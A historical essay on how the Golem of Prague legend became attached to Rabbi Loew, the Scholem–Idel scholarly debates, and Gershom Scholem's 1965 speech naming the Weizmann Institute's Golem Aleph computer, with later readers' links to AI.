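Loew died in 1609, and nobody who knew him mentioned a golem. In *The Golem of Prague in Recent Rabbinic Literature*, Leiman (2010) found no mention of one in Loew's many books, his epitaph or the first full biography of him, which a Prague rabbi published in 1745. The most telling omission is in a 1780 sermon by Yedidiah Weil, who was born in Prague. Weil argued that golems had existed close to his own time and named those of Elijah of Chelm and of Avigdor Kara, a Prague rabbi who died in 1439, but not Loew's. Four years later, Saul Berlin listed a miracle of Loew's but credited a golem to a different rabbi.

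Dekel and Gurley (2025), in *The Golem, the Ghost, and the Rose*, trace the Prague story to a novel that Seligmann Kohn published in 1834. *The Accidental Golem Hunters* (2017) describes how they had earlier found a version in a Viennese magazine from 1836. Scholem thought that storytellers had moved the legend from Elijah of Chelm to Loew, apparently in the second half of the eighteenth century. Leiman suggests that the legend may have passed to Loew from Kara, whom people in Prague had largely forgotten by then. Either could be correct, since Kara lived in Prague and the legend of Elijah includes a dangerous servant. Scholem's date is possible if people told the story for some decades before anyone printed it, but the written evidence starts in 1834.

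Many people now picture a different golem, one that protects the Jews of Prague. This version owes most to Yudl Rosenberg, a Polish rabbi who later moved to Canada. In his Hebrew book of 1909 (some library accounts date it a year or more earlier), Loew makes the golem in 1580 to defend the community against the blood libel, the false charge that Jews murdered Christians for their blood. The golem serves him for ten years. Rosenberg presented the book as an eyewitness account by Loew's son-in-law, taken from a manuscript in the Royal Library at Metz.

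The Metz library never existed, as Scholem wrote in a review of 1924–25, when he was still a librarian. Leiman (2004), in *The Adventure of the Maharal of Prague in London*, shows that the cardinal whom Loew debates in Rosenberg's book did not exist either, and that Rosenberg took the plot of another of his Loew stories from Arthur Conan Doyle. In the 2010 article, Leiman adds that nobody has found evidence that the historical Loew ever averted a blood libel.

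Leiman defends Rosenberg against the charge of fraud because a volume in honour of Rosenberg's seventieth birthday listed the book under folk literature. But that volume dates from 1931, and readers of the book had good reason to believe the story, since the foreword in Posen Library's *The Golem* describes a treasure that had lain in a library for three hundred years and criticizes people who call the story a legend.

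### Idel's objections

Scholem wrote that a person who makes a golem is "in some sense competing with God's creation of Adam". Idel thinks this is true of very few texts. The kabbalists he cites believed that a righteous person could come so close to God that divine power worked through him, and they regarded a golem as proof of that closeness. He points out that in the Jeremiah story a heavenly voice permits the study of Sefer Yetzirah, and only the golem objects to the result. He suspects the objection came from outside Judaism. In an Arabic book on agriculture and magic, which Idel dates to the tenth century or earlier, a sorcerer makes a man who can't speak, and the king forbids him to make another in case it corrupts the faith of the masses.

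Idel has shown that Scholem generalised too far, but he overstates his own case when he treats the rivalry as a foreign addition. Before the voice permits Abraham to study, it asks whether he wants to be God's equal. The Jeremiah story is also hard to dismiss as unrepresentative, since Idel himself calls it one of the most influential golem traditions.

Scholem and Idel also disagree about the erased letter. Scholem read the altered inscription as "God is dead", a phrase Nietzsche wrote centuries after the inscription. Idel answers that "truth" is a name of God in that line, and that "dead" refers to the golem. The parable supports Idel, because the architect loses his customers but stays alive. Jeremiah's torn clothes support Scholem, since Jews tear their clothes at a death or on hearing blasphemy. Even so, the golem fears that people will forget God, which is very different from what Nietzsche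 meant.

Scholem and Idel mostly agree on the order of events. Like Scholem, Idel finds no emphasis on the golem's practical use before the legends of the seventeenth century, dates the physically dangerous golem to the last decades of the sixteenth, and sees no historical reason to credit Loew with a golem. He also thinks that Jews knew several traditions about artificial men before the German pietists wrote theirs down, so the pietists did not invent the idea.

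Scholem's explanation of why the golem is dangerous is less well supported than his dates. He attributed the danger to the raw force of the earth from which the golem was made. This fits the Chelm and Grimm stories, in which the golem keeps growing, but it fits Weisel's version less well. Weisel's golem doesn't grow, and it works without trouble until the rabbi forgets to take the name out of its mouth.

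## How the Weizmann Institute's computer became Golem Aleph

Chaim Leib Pekeris (1908–1993), a mathematician and geophysicist from Lithuania, trained in the United States and first encountered electronic computers there in 1943. In 1947 Chaim Weizmann, a chemist and later Israel's first president, invited him to Rehovot to head a department of applied mathematics. Pekeris accepted on condition that the institute build a computer like the one John von Neumann was planning at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Albert Einstein, who sat on the advisory committee, doubted that such a small country needed one. *The 1958 Pekeris-Accad-WEIZAC Ground-Breaking Collaboration that Computed Ground States of Two-Electron Atoms* (2010) recounts that the engineer Gerald Estrin later raised the same doubt with von Neumann, who told him not to worry, because if nobody else used the machine "Pekeris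 will use it full time".

Estrin, who had worked on the Princeton computer, led the team that built WEIZAC, the Weizmann Automatic Computer, in 1954 and 1955. It cost about $50,000, a fifth of the institute's annual budget. According to *WEIZAC (Weizmann Automatic Computer)*, the team had no proper laboratory and assembled some of the computer in a bicycle repair shop. Leviathan and Corry, in *WEIZAC*, call it "the first Zionist electronic computer" because Pekeris saw science and technology as a way to develop the new state and Jewish supporters abroad helped make the project possible. Scholem had also thought of his manuscripts as national work, but he wanted to renew a culture rather than, like Pekeris, to modernise an economy.

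WEIZAC began to fail in 1959. The institute based its replacement on another American design, the Illinois computer. Smil Ruhman, who had come to Rehovot on a Fulbright fellowship, decided to use printed circuits with a new kind of switching transistor, which made the new machine ten times as powerful as the Illinois computer. JTA, the Jewish news agency, reported that it cost $800,000 and calculated to 19 decimal places, compared with 13 for the Illinois computer at the same speed. Pekeris used it to plot ocean tides and currents.

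### Who asked whom

According to the National Library of Israel's *The Maharal's Robot* (2018), Scholem contacted Pekeris when he heard that the new computer was finished and suggested calling it Golem Aleph. Pekeris agreed on the condition that Scholem come to the dedication and explain why.

Michael Rosen gives a different account in *What we can learn about AI from Jewish myth*, a Washington Examiner extract from his book on the subject. He writes that the institute's chairman invited Scholem some weeks after being captivated by his phrase "the Golem of Rehovoth". In *Ignorance and Bliss*, Lilla reports only that Scholem was asked to preside and that he named the machine.

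The library's account of the invitation is more convincing. Pekeris and Scholem knew each other, and the National Library of Israel's *WEIZAC and GOLEM* mentions Scholem and the novelist Agnon among Pekeris's contacts outside science. Scholem also ended his address with a joking complaint that the institute had "preferred Chaim Pekeris to me", which would fit if Pekeris had persuaded him to speak. The chairman may still have sent the formal invitation, in which case both accounts are true.

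### A name older than the ceremony

Scholem dedicated the computer on 17 June 1965. Lilla dates the speech to 1969, which must be a slip, because the American magazine *Commentary* printed it in 1966. The date the computer started working is less certain.

The National Library dates Golem Aleph's completion to 1963 and says the institute shut WEIZAC down to make room for it. *WEIZAC (Weizmann Automatic Computer)* gives 29 December 1963 for the shutdown. Weizmann USA's *Advancing Technology*, which quotes the mathematician Aviezri Fraenkel on WEIZAC's last days, gives 1964, which could be less than a week later.

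The next day, the newspaper *Maariv* ran a headline about preparations in Rehovot for the presentation of "Golem B". This is odd, since Golem B, or Golem Bet, was a later twin of Golem Aleph, which had not yet had its ceremony.

According to JTA's undated report, the institute "today put into use" a computer nicknamed the Golem, and Pekeris now plans to build a "Super Golem" to attempt problems such as predicting the next day's weather. The report also mentions an American computer that had cost $1,100,000 the year before. This was probably the CDC 1604A, which reached the institute in 1963, and if so the report dates from 1964. A second Golem was still only a plan then, so *Maariv* can hardly have been announcing one in December 1963. Unless the National Library has misdated the clipping, the newspaper was probably counting WEIZAC as the first golem and its successor as the second.

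The institute most likely finished the computer around the end of 1963, began using it in 1964 and dedicated it in June 1965. However, *WEIZAC (Weizmann Automatic Computer)* dates the start of construction to 1963, which is very late for a machine that other accounts describe as complete that year. The date may refer to a later stage of the work.

The *Maariv* headline also makes it unlikely that Scholem thought of the name a few weeks before the ceremony, as Rosen says. Either he suggested it in 1963, when he heard that the computer was finished, or he made official a nickname that people in Rehovot were already using. No account dates the suggestion. Rosen's timing may come from newspaper coverage in the spring of 1965, since the National Library illustrates the naming with a clipping from *The Sentinel* of 22 April.

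### The legend as Scholem told it in Rehovot

"Once upon a time there was a great rabbi in Prague," Scholem began, and he told the story of Rabbi Loew and the forgotten Sabbath. In both Lilla's account and the National Library's summary, the golem grows to a great size before it rages through the streets, a detail from the Chelm legends that is not in Weisel's version. In the library's summary and in Collet's *Du Golem de Prague à celui de Rehovot* (2008), the golem also protects the Jews from attack. If these accounts follow Scholem closely, he borrowed that role from Yudl Rosenberg, whose invented source he had himself exposed, and combined layers of the legend that he had kept apart in his research so that he could tell one good story at the ceremony.

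He named two founders of the new magic, von Neumann and Norbert Wiener, who he said had "contributed more than anyone else" to it. WEIZAC followed the Princeton design of von Neumann, who died in 1957 and had defended the project against Einstein's doubts. Wiener's contribution was more general. In 1948 he had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Its central idea is feedback, in which the results of a system's actions change what it does next. Collet gives the example of an electric heater with a thermostat. The heater warms the room until the thermostat cuts the current, and the room then cools until the heater comes on again.

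Scholem was not the first to connect the golem with computers, although he knew far more about golems than those who had done so before him. Wiener had already put the golem in the title of his 1964 book, *God and Golem, Inc.* According to Collet, Wiener liked to present himself as a spiritual descendant of Rabbi Loew.

### Twenty-two letters, two digits

Scholem mainly compared the two golems by their alphabets. The old golem depended on combinations of the 22 Hebrew letters, which the kabbalists regarded as the elements of the world, while the new one, he said, "knows only of two", the digits 0 and 1. He said everything can be translated into these two signs, and whatever can't be translated can't be given to the machine as information. He called this progress and thought the old kabbalists would have been glad of "this simplification of their own system".

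An example that Scholem did not use shows how a computer can store Hebrew words in binary. Four binary digits have 2⁴ = 16 arrangements, too few for the 22 Hebrew letters, but five have 2⁵ = 32. Numbering the letters from 0 to 21 makes alef 00000, mem 01100 and tav 10101. In some legends, the word *emet*, "truth", on a golem's forehead animates it, and removing the alef destroys it by leaving *met*, "dead". In binary, *emet* is 00000 01100 10101, and a computer can turn it into *met* by deleting the first five digits.

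The computer can do the same with any other code, however, which weakens the comparison. If the engineers had numbered the letters backwards, it would have worked just as well, because the digits stand for letters only by agreement. For the kabbalists, the link between a letter and the world was real and nobody could reassign it, which is why Abulafia thought mispronouncing a letter was so dangerous. Scholem had spent decades on these texts and knew this. His comparison holds for the procedure, since in both cases a maker gets a large effect by putting a few simple signs in the right order.

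The comparison also suits some golems better than others. The medieval instructions involve combining letters, while the Prague golem needs only the slip of paper in its mouth. The National Library's summary connects the two by describing how the letters "took shape as the name of God".

### Energy, looks and size

Scholem also said that both golems need energy, which one gets from the name of God and the other from electricity. The comparison fits how they are stopped, since removing the slip of paper is like cutting the current. But the name is also writing, so in the legend one object supplies both the power and the text. A computer gets its power and its program separately, so a machine with a faulty program and a good power supply will keep producing wrong answers.

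Scholem admitted that he had difficulty with the human shape, which the golem of Prague had and Golem Aleph lacked. "External beauty has been denied to him," he said, and he hoped to learn in due time what "spiritual beauties" lurked inside. Rosen writes that Scholem described both creations as made in the image of their creators, but that is hard to reconcile with this passage.

The golem of Prague grew when it became violent, whereas Scholem expected computers to shrink as engineers improved them, and he was right. The contrast also makes the machine sound harmless, because the golem in the Chelm stories becomes dangerous by growing, but a computer's size has little to do with its power.

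### A golem that can learn

In his last comparison, Scholem doubted that the golem of Prague could correct its mistakes, but said the new one seemed able "in some ways, to learn and to improve himself". To him, this made the modern kabbalists, the computer's engineers, more successful than the ancient ones.

He didn't explain which ways he meant. The jobs JTA listed for the machine were long numerical calculations, which require accuracy and speed but no learning. He may have been thinking of Wiener's idea of feedback, or of what people expected computers to do soon.

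In the legend Scholem had just told, the rabbi made the mistake, and the golem could have corrected it only by taking the name out of its own mouth. The man in the Jeremiah story does something similar when he erases his own alef. Scholem left that story out, though it would have given him an example of a golem who corrects his makers.

David Ben-Gurion, Israel's first prime minister, had been more sceptical. In a 1957 letter, two years after the newspaper *Hatzofe* announced WEIZAC as an "electronic brain", he doubted that a machine could think. Scholem's praise doesn't strictly contradict him, because a machine might improve its results without thinking, but Scholem was willing to leave open what was happening inside the machine.

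### "Don't destroy the world"

Scholem ended his speech by saying he had complained all his days that the Weizmann Institute would not fund an "Institute for Experimental Demonology and Magic". It had preferred applied mathematics "and its sinister possibilities", he said. He resigned himself to this and told the golem and its creator, "develop peacefully and don't destroy the world".

Rosen takes this as a warning and thinks Scholem had identified the central problem of modern technology, how to benefit from machines while supervising them. Apart from the ending, his one good piece of evidence is that Scholem described the golem as a creature under its maker's control that may have "a dangerous tendency to outgrow that control". But as Rosen quotes it, that sentence is about the golem, not the computer. It sums up the legends accurately, and Scholem would have had to say something like it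 to any audience that didn't know them.

Cathy Gelbin, a historian of film and culture, reads the speech as optimistic instead. In *The Golem* (2021), she argues that Scholem was reclaiming the golem from writers who had made it a sign of Jewish decadence, and turning it into a constructive emblem of Jewish technology. She notes that in 1915 he wrote a poem lamenting Gustav Meyrink's treatment of the figure in his novel *The Golem*. The tone of the speech supports her, since Scholem told his audience that the computer could "well compete with the Golem of Prague". Her account of his motive is weaker, because fifty years separate the poem from the speech and none of the passages she quotes from the speech mentions Meyrink or antisemitism. She also mistakenly calls the machine Israel's first computer, though WEIZAC came earlier.

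Scholem's comparisons support Gelbin's reading. Except in looks, he found the computer better wherever it differed from the old Golem: it needs fewer signs, it will get smaller, and it may learn. A machine that changes itself is harder for its makers to predict, so a speaker who wanted to alarm his listeners would hardly have given self-improvement as a reason for congratulation. Scholem also put the plea at the end of a joke about demonology.

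Still, Scholem chose a legend in which the servant wrecks the town, and he addressed his last words to the creator as well as the creature. In 1965 "don't destroy the world" would also have reminded many people of nuclear weapons, which von Neumann had helped to develop. The plea is best understood as a joke with a real worry behind it. Scholem didn't say how a computer might get out of control or what anyone should do about it.

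### In print, and among later readers

Scholem thought well enough of the speech to reprint it. After *Commentary* published it as "The Golem of Prague and the Golem of Rehovoth", a German version, *Der Golem von Prag und der Golem von Rehovot* (1970), appeared in the second volume of his essay collection *Judaica*. A year later he included the six-page English text in *The Messianic Idea in Judaism* (1971), among seventeen essays on Jewish spirituality. Most readers have therefore read the speech, with its joke about applied mathematics for an audience of scientists, alongside his serious work on messianism.

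Many recent readers credit Scholem with foresight. Rabbi Richard Baroff, in *Is Artificial Intelligence the New ‘Golem’?*, praises him for seeing sixty years ago that the technology could do both good and harm. Baroff connects the golem with the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting an AI system to do what people actually want, because in some stories the golem follows its orders too literally. In the story Scholem told, the golem runs wild because the rabbi forgets to switch it off, which is much closer to Baroff's other question, whether people will be able to turn such machines off in time. Rosen also recommends some kind of "kill switch".

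Scholem foresaw that computers would shrink, and he noticed early that machines able to learn would differ from other machines. But the idea of danger came from the legend of the golem of Prague, which includes a disaster, so comparing any new machine to that golem suggests a disaster whether or not there is reason to expect one.

Other writers have become wary of the comparison for roughly this reason. Kerstein (2010), in *The Golem*, observes that the golem has stood for the atomic bomb, the computer, biotechnology, industrial production and almost any other advance that has frightened people. A metaphor this broad explains little about computers in particular. Kerstein thinks it also misses what the legend means to Jews, for whom the golem is above all an avenger and a symbol of regaining power. An essay in the journal Sapir (2023) considers whether "artificial", "intelligence" and "Jewish"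 together equal the golem and answers "Maybe, maybe not", because the Yiddish word *goylem* can be an insult for someone stupid. The essay still keeps the golem as something "we can think with".
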